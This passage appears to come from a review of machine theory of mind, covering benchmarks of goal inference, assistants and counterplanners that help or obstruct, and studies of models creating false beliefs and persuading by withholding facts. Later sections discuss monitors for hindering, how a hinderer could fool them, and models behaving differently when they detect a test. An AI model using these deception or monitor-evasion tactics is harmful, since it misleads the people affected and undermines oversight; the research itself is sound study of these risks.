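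Free descriptions avoid these problems, but someone has to score them. In the triangle test by Zhang and colleagues, the tested models scored fairly close to typical adults on clips of chasing and following, and fell well short only on clips of coaxing, mocking and deceiving. The judges were language models that were given the intended meaning of each clip. They had done well on a set of reference descriptions, but the researchers did not check their scores for the tested models against scores from human judges.

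Majority labels also discard how much raters agree. If 11 of 20 raters call a scene friendly and nine call it adversarial, the scene gets the same label as one on which all 20 agree. A model that gives "friendly" a probability of 55% describes those divided raters much better than one that gives it 99%, yet both count as correct.

Garcia and Isik point out that their adjusted video network's accuracy on PHASE relations (81%) is close to average human agreement (about 83%). That makes the network comparable to a typical individual rater, but 83% isn't the ceiling, because a model that always predicted the majority label would score 100%. One hundred scenes are also too few to rank the leading models. If SIMPLE (83%) and SocialGNN (76%) made unrelated errors, researchers would need about 520 scenes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

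Adult ratings are a stable standard within one pool of raters, because another 20 people from the same pool should give nearly the same averages. Split-half reliability cannot show whether adults elsewhere would agree, since both halves come from that pool. Netanyahu and colleagues recruited their raters on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Garcia and Isik adjusted their networks using judgments from people who were all recruited through a US university platform and had an average age of 19.5, and they warn that these judgments mostly reflect Western social norms. People who play different games might see a game of tag as a threat, and agreement among American students would not reveal that.

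### Helping and hindering at home

MuMA-ToM, the household test by Shi and colleagues, tests judgments of helping and hindering directly, whereas PHASE's broader labels also cover collaborators and rivals. MuMA-ToM has 900 questions about 225 episodes, shown partly in video and partly in text. A third of the questions ask whether someone is helping, hindering or acting independently. The others ask what one person believes about the objects in the house or thinks the other person wants.

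Eighteen people answered a sample of 90 questions, three people to each question. They averaged 93.5%, and the majority was right on nearly all of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the vision-language models tested in 2024, averaged 56.4% overall and 43.9% on helping and hindering. The models often failed to tell deliberate hindering from an attempt to help that went wrong because the helper was misinformed.

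Some of the errors came from poor vision, since the models missed objects that were small or partly hidden. But GPT-4o averaged only 53.2% even when the researchers gave it a correct account of what everyone had done. Their own method, LIMP, uses GPT-4o to estimate how likely a person with the belief and intention in each possible answer would be to act and speak as observed, and then applies Bayes' rule. LIMP scored 76.6%, even though it had to extract the actions from the video. It works because GPT-4o was much better at inventing a lie for someone who wanted to hinder than at recognising that someone was hindering by lying.

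When Shi and colleagues removed the inverse-planning step from LIMP, its score fell to 55.3%. This comparison isolates the effect of inverse planning better than the one between SIMPLE and SocialGNN, because both versions of LIMP use the same language model.

Newer models do well without that step. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* that GPT-5.4 by itself answered 85.45% of the MuMA-ToM questions correctly, including 84.67% of those on helping and hindering, though we can't tell from the score how it did so. With PIP-ToM, a method that keeps a separate record of what each character could have seen and heard, GPT-5.4 reached 94.56%. This is slightly above the human average, but that average comes from only about 270 answers, so the difference could easily be chance. On the helping and hindering questions alone, people scored higher than PIP-ToM,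 at 94.4% to 89%.

A model's score can also vary a good deal between studies. GPT-4o alone scored 50.6% in the original test and 63.55% in Liao and colleagues' test, perhaps because the two teams presented the episodes differently.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only vision-language model in the 2026 PHASE comparison, is now out of date. It did comparatively well in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (2025), which used films that show people only as moving dots. It chose the right one of three answers about social interactions 50% of the time, compared with 29% for Claude Opus 4.1. A later model, Gemini 3 Pro, had the highest score in *SocialReasonBench* (2026), a test based on narrative videos. Models in that test were generally better at recognising intentions than at explaining causes or working out what would have happened if someone had acted differently.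 Some models received video with sound and others received 32 silent frames, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

### Scenes that separate models better

Average scores understate the differences between models when most scenes are easy for all of them. Suppose two models give the same answer on 80 of 100 scenes and match people on 70 of those. On the other 20, one model matches people 15 times and the other five times, so their total scores are 85% and 75%. If the models disagreed on all 100 scenes and matched people at the same rates as on those 20, they would score 75% and 25%.

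Malik and colleagues followed this principle when they chose the clips for their brain-imaging study. Tug-of-war scenes would also suit such a test, because the shared movement suggests friendship while the goals imply rivalry.

Matched versions of one scene can separate models whose average scores are close. Liao and colleagues wrote four versions of each of 50 stories in which a character sees an object before someone moves it. The versions differ in which of two new places the object goes to and whether the character sees the move. GPT-4o correctly identified where the character thinks the object is 57% of the time, and PIP-ToM without its record of who saw what did so 61% of the time. But the reduced PIP-ToM was right every time the character saw the move and only 22% of the time when the character did not. All its wrong answers gave the object's real location. GPT-4o's errors followed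 no such simple pattern, and it got both versions in which the character saw the move right in only 42% of the stories. The complete PIP-ToM got all four versions right in 96% of the stories.

Designers could extend Hamlin's elephant experiment in the same way, using four versions that show the same push but vary what the pushed agent wanted and whether the pusher knew it.

New environments matter most for models that learn from examples. Four-fifths of PHASE's test animations have layouts that do not occur in the training set, and nine show a kind of interaction found only in the test set. But nine animations are too few to score separately, and the same program made the training and test scenes. Animations made by another team with a different program would be a harder test for both SIMPLE and the networks.

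Graded answers distinguish near misses from larger errors. When Netanyahu and colleagues allowed each model three guesses about a goal, Actor Relation Graph improved from 49% to 81%, while SIMPLE improved only from 87% to 91%. Actor Relation Graph had often ranked the right goal second or third. Among human raters, an even split between "helping" and "hindering" could mean that everyone is unsure or that two confident groups disagree. A model of how one viewer thinks should give the two answers similar probabilities only if individual viewers are unsure, so researchers should ask each rater for a degree of confidence, as Ullman and colleagues did in 2009.

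Prediction tests don't need a list of answer choices or a majority judgment, because predictions can be checked against what happens next. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark of Gandhi and colleagues uses this idea for single agents. In PHASE, a model watches the first five seconds and predicts where everything will move during the next five. SIMPLE's average error was 3.84 units of distance, compared with about 7 for two neural networks, but SIMPLE again had a planner like the one that moved the agents.

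Asking for predictions could also settle what SIMPLE got wrong about the stolen ball. Researchers could stop the animation while red and green are still pulling, and ask people and models what green would do if red let go and left. If green wants the ball at its own landmark, it should take the ball there. If it only wants to keep the ball away from red's landmark, it has no reason to keep pulling once red has left.

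## Using goal inference to help and to obstruct

In the tests described so far, a machine watches other agents and judges what they are doing. A machine that can also act can use the same judgments to help or obstruct them. In the 2009 model by Ullman and colleagues, a helper and a hinderer make the same predictions about the smaller agent, Small. They differ only in the sign of ρ, which measures how much they care about Small's reward.

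A machine that labels scenes well can infer the sign of ρ in other agents, but its labels don't show whether its own ρ is positive, negative or zero.

### Two doors

Suppose a person is walking towards one of two doors and has no time to try the other. A machine guesses which door the person is heading for, and its best guess is correct with probability *p*. If both doors are locked and the machine can unlock one, it can help the person get through with probability *p*. It can also stop the person with probability *p* if both doors are open and it can block one. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore adds 40 percentage points to the success rate of both helping and hindering.

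In real situations, a helper often needs to know more about a person's goal than a hinderer does. If both doors are at the end of one corridor, a hinderer can block the corridor without knowing which door the person wants. A helper who clears the same corridor still has to unlock the right door. With ten doors, blocking the corridor works every time, while a helper who unlocks a door at random succeeds one time in ten. A plan fails if any necessary step fails, so a hinderer can choose a step that all the likely plans share. Better goal inference may therefore benefit a helper more, though it still matters to a hinderer who wants to stop one person without stopping everyone else, or without anyone noticing.

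The person's own behaviour can also make their goal easier or harder to infer. Someone who sees a helper unlocking the wrong door can say so, but they have good reason to hide their goal from a hinderer. Suppose a person on a grid stands six steps from a wall, with one door three steps to the left along the wall and another three steps to the right. Every shortest route to either door takes nine steps. If the person goes sideways first, the first step reveals the goal, but if they walk forward first, the goal stays hidden until the seventh. A machine that needs five steps to reach either door would arrive in time to block it in the first case but too late in the second.

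Both routes are equally short, so this person can hide the goal without traveling any farther. Someone who wants a door unlocked should reveal the goal by going sideways first, while someone who fears being shut out should hide it by going forward first. If the machine is unfamiliar, the person has to guess whether it will help or hinder before deciding how much of the goal to reveal.

Human helping also differs from hindering in more than its aim. Ullman and colleagues point out that a helper in their model acts only if Small has some chance of gaining a reward, whereas people often help others pursue goals that are probably out of reach. A hinderer has no comparable reason to obstruct someone who is going to fail anyway.

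### An assistant that infers goals from actions and words

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant called CLIPS. In one of its two test settings, a person and a robot move around a grid where four coloured gems often lie behind locked doors. Each key opens doors of its own colour. The person wants one of the gems but doesn't say which, and may ask only for "the red key" when there are three.

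CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both of them, carries out their own part and mentions some of the robot's. For each possible goal, it works out such plans and calculates how likely someone following them would have been to make the observed moves and give the observed instruction. A language model supplies the probability of the wording. In outline, Bayes' rule then gives

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

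The robot doesn't use its own actions as evidence when it infers the person's goal. Otherwise, if it had been standing still, it might infer that the person wanted something that required no help.

Finally, CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals the person might have, so it can help without knowing the exact goal. In one problem, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. One leads to both gems the person might want, so the robot unlocks that one. Helpers, too, can use a step that several goals share, when that step is the one that needs doing.

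On 30 gem problems, CLIPS gave the right gem an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for 100 human raters. A version that used only the instruction averaged 0.55, and one that used only the person's movements averaged 0.31. CLIPS also identified 97% of the best ways to help, compared with 85% for the raters, and its judgments about how to help correlated with theirs at 0.96. The instruction-only version's plans were 26% longer on average, and the movement-only version's were 68% longer.

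These results come from a simulated person who followed a joint plan, much as CLIPS assumes people do. The robot also stopped updating its estimate of the goal after the instruction, so the experiment did not test how much a person's corrections would help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest later versions ask questions when unsure.

Making CLIPS choose the action with the highest expected cost would turn it into an obstructor, but a clumsy one, because its cost estimates assume that the robot will cooperate from the next step on. The goal inference would work just as well at first, but it relies on people telling the robot what they need, and they would stop doing so once they noticed it was obstructing them.

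### Planning to stop someone

In automated planning, *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2022) describes a program designed to obstruct an opponent whose goal it isn't given. The program starts with a list of possible goals and removes those that no longer fit the opponent's actions. It then looks for landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. When the remaining goals share a landmark, the program makes it false if it can do so while the opponent still needs it.

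In their main example, a fugitive may be leaving a city by bus, train or plane. The fugitive's first move makes the plane unlikely. The likely routes to the bus and the train share a stretch of road, so the police can block it without finding out which of the two the fugitive wants. This is similar to the shared corridor, except that the police needed some goal inference to discover that the stretch was shared.

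An earlier version of the program stood still until it found something to block, which was often too late. The new version first moves to a point that is close, on average, to the places where it might need to intervene. Pozanco and colleagues tested both versions on 100 random problems in each of four settings. They also tested versions that moved at random or headed for a randomly chosen target while waiting. The table gives the share of opponents stopped, to the nearest 10%.

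| Setting | Possible goals | Waits | Moves at random | Heads for a random target | Moves to a central point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police chasing a fugitive | 3 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Painting blocks so a robot can't spell a word | 5 | 30% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| A Martian disrupting a rover's experiments | 6 | 70% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| A company competing to hire graduates | 5 | 70% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

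The opponents were easy in some respects. Each followed a fixed, optimal plan and never reacted to being obstructed, and the program had access to every move and a complete list of possible goals. A fugitive who took the forward-first route in the grid example would still be following an optimal plan, but the program would take longer to infer the goal. Moving to a central point should help against such a fugitive because it doesn't require knowing the goal, but the experiment didn't include opponents who were trying to hide their goals.

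Obstruction is also not always wrong. Most people would want the police to stop the fugitive, and an assistant with a positive ρ towards the fugitive would be dangerous.

### Predicting well and acting badly

CLIPS and the counterplanning program use their inferences because their designers connected inference to action. A language model may not make that connection. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to them. They measure functional theory of mind by regret:

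regret = sum over all rounds of (reward from the best possible play − reward received)

In the simplest experiment, language models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point and a loss −1, so a player choosing at random would have a regret of about 1 per round. LLaMA-2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97. If it had played the winning response to each of its predictions, its regret would have been 0.05.

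To test whether the models might have been too kind to exploit a predictable opponent, Riemer and colleagues added a game that rewards coordination and the prisoner's dilemma, which mixes shared and conflicting interests. In the coordination game, another model, Mixtral, predicted its partner correctly 97% of the time, but its regret was 2.06 per round, compared with 0.22 if it had acted on its predictions. These models failed to act on their predictions even when doing so would have benefited both players.

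A newer reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, showed the opposite pattern in rock-paper-scissors. Its regret against a fixed opponent was 0.07, although it predicted only 64% of the moves correctly. Acting on those predictions would have given it a regret of 0.54. Its regret was much higher, at 0.91, against an opponent that responded to its moves. A model's prediction score can therefore understate or overstate its ability to act. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this mismatch the "knowing-doing gap". The vision-language models that could describe the director's view but moved the wrong block had a similar problem.

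Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, found that which model looks most capable can depend on whether the models have to influence characters' beliefs or answer questions about them. They gave models goals such as making one character believe that another is in a particular room. The models could not talk to the characters, so they had to move objects and send characters in and out of rooms so that each character saw only the events that would lead to the intended beliefs. In a matching question test, the models read a story in which characters had formed the same beliefs, then answered questions about those beliefs. The table shows how four of the six models did on 440 tasks involving false beliefs.

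| Model | Answered every question correctly | Created the required beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

GPT-5 was the worst of the four models at answering questions about false beliefs but by far the best at creating them. It was also the only model that did better than the human participants. Ranking the models by their scores on the questions would have nearly reversed their order by ability to mislead people.

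All the models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues consider encouraging, although the difference was much smaller for GPT-5. The researchers expect the same skill to be useful for teaching and assistance, but warn that an agent could use it to frame another agent for its own actions. The experiment assigned the models their goals, so it can't show which beliefs they would choose to create on their own.

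### Whether better inference makes models more persuasive

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a deception game called Hoodwinked, killers controlled by GPT-4 got away with their crimes more often than killers controlled by smaller models. This is weak evidence that better inference about minds made the difference, because larger models are better at many things.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, kept the model the same and varied whether it could see what a target knew and valued or had to ask. The model had to persuade the target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target lacked some of the facts and would have preferred a different proposal if it had known them all, so the model had to reveal certain facts and withhold others.

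OpenAI's o3 tried to persuade a bot that responded only to relevant facts. It succeeded 65% of the time when it could see information about the bot's mental state and 6% when it could not. Human persuaders succeeded 22% of the time with the information and 29% without it. When o3 lacked the information, it asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts, including ones it should have held back. Having the information evidently made o3 far better at manipulating the bot, but o3 was poor at getting it by itself.

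With human targets, o3 had much less need to see what the target knew and valued. It persuaded 51% of people without this information and 66% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. People may volunteer what they know, and they may go along with the persuader when two options seem equally good. In about a fifth of the games, people also made a better choice for themselves than the bot target would have made with the same facts, so persuading them did not always mean misleading them.

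In a third experiment, the targets had their own views on the policies. Access to those views raised o3's success rate from 43% to 94%. But the 94% comes from only 18 games, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games. There is therefore strong evidence that better inference makes models more persuasive with the bot, but the evidence for people is uncertain. Offering someone plenty of arguments, like blocking a corridor, can work without knowing much about the person, so limiting a model's ability to infer mental states would not reliably prevent manipulation.

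### Recognising who is hindering

Inferring motives can also protect people from obstruction. In *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"*, Kleiman-Weiner simulated the evolution of agents whose interactions never had quite the same payoffs twice. Agents that inferred others' motives and preferred to cooperate with those who shared their strategy could sustain cooperation. They also outcompeted standard strategies such as tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game those strategies were designed for. Inference helped partly because it let agents avoid partners who would take advantage of them.

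Kleiman-Weiner also had people play games in which two circles move around a grid to score points. After a single ambiguous move, players could tell whether a partner meant to cooperate or compete, and they soon responded in kind. A machine with this ability could warn someone that another agent was working against them. *AVCORP* (2026) applies theory of mind to the related task of identifying and resisting deception.

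Such a monitor would need to be very accurate if hindering is rare. Suppose that 1 in 100 interactions involves hindering, and a monitor labels 90% of both hindering and harmless interactions correctly. Out of 10,000 interactions, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 990, so only one warning in twelve would be right. On a balanced set of test scenes, 90% of its warnings would be right, so the test would not reveal this problem. A hinderer could reduce the monitor's accuracy further by using the same kind of inference to choose obstructions that look like honest mistakes.

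### Testing the motive

Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers should measure functional theory of mind partly to find out how far AI systems could exploit people. The two-door example suggests an objection to this. A good assistant would also score highly, since it differs from an obstructor in its motive. Developers who treated a high score itself as a danger sign would therefore penalise the ability that makes an assistant useful.

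I think the score is still necessary, though the objection is right about how to interpret it. A machine's motive can come from whoever instructs it. The models in Slater and colleagues' experiment created false beliefs because the researchers told them to, and a machine that is friendly by default might do the same for a user with bad intentions. Capability tests that cover action as well as labelling indicate how much harm that user could do. A high score on such tests is a reason to test the machine's motives more carefully and to limit what users can ask of it.

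A test of disposition would have to estimate the machine's own ρ, for example by applying inverse planning to the machine. If unlocking a door would raise someone's expected reward by 0.5 and has an action cost 1 higher than doing nothing, a machine that reliably unlocks it behaves as though ρ were greater than 2. If it reliably takes an action with the same cost that lowers the person's expected reward by 0.5, it behaves as though ρ were below −2. Testers could vary the cost until the machine changes its choice.

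They would also have to distinguish bad motives from bad guesses, since a helper that misreads the goal may open the wrong door. Suppose the machine must open exactly one of two locked doors, and the testers gradually make the goal clearer, so that *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. With a helper, the person's chance of getting through rises from 50% to 90%. With a hinderer, which opens the door it thinks the person doesn't want, the chance falls from 50% to 10%, and with an indifferent machine it stays at 50%. Testers can therefore infer the motive from the direction of change, even when the machine makes many mistakes. However, a flat result could also come from a machine whose goal is to help but which, like LLaMA-2, doesn't act on its predictions.

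The machine should itself have no use for either door, because a rival who wants the same thing can look like a hinderer, as in the scene with the stolen ball. Testers should also vary who the person is, what the machine has been told to do and what it stands to gain. *CoopEval* (2026) has a suitable structure for varying what the machine stands to gain, since it crosses four social dilemmas with four kinds of mechanism for encouraging cooperation. A cooperative outcome is not enough by itself, because *SODE* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions often cooperate by passively complying, which leaves them open to exploitation, and that their final scores can look the same as those of models that behave quite differently.

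Even a well-designed test would have two problems. A model may detect that it is taking a test and behave differently elsewhere. Slater and colleagues raise this possibility, although they saw no sign of it in their experiment. The average ρ can also be positive for a machine that occasionally obstructs people. If it did so in one of every thousand situations, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.
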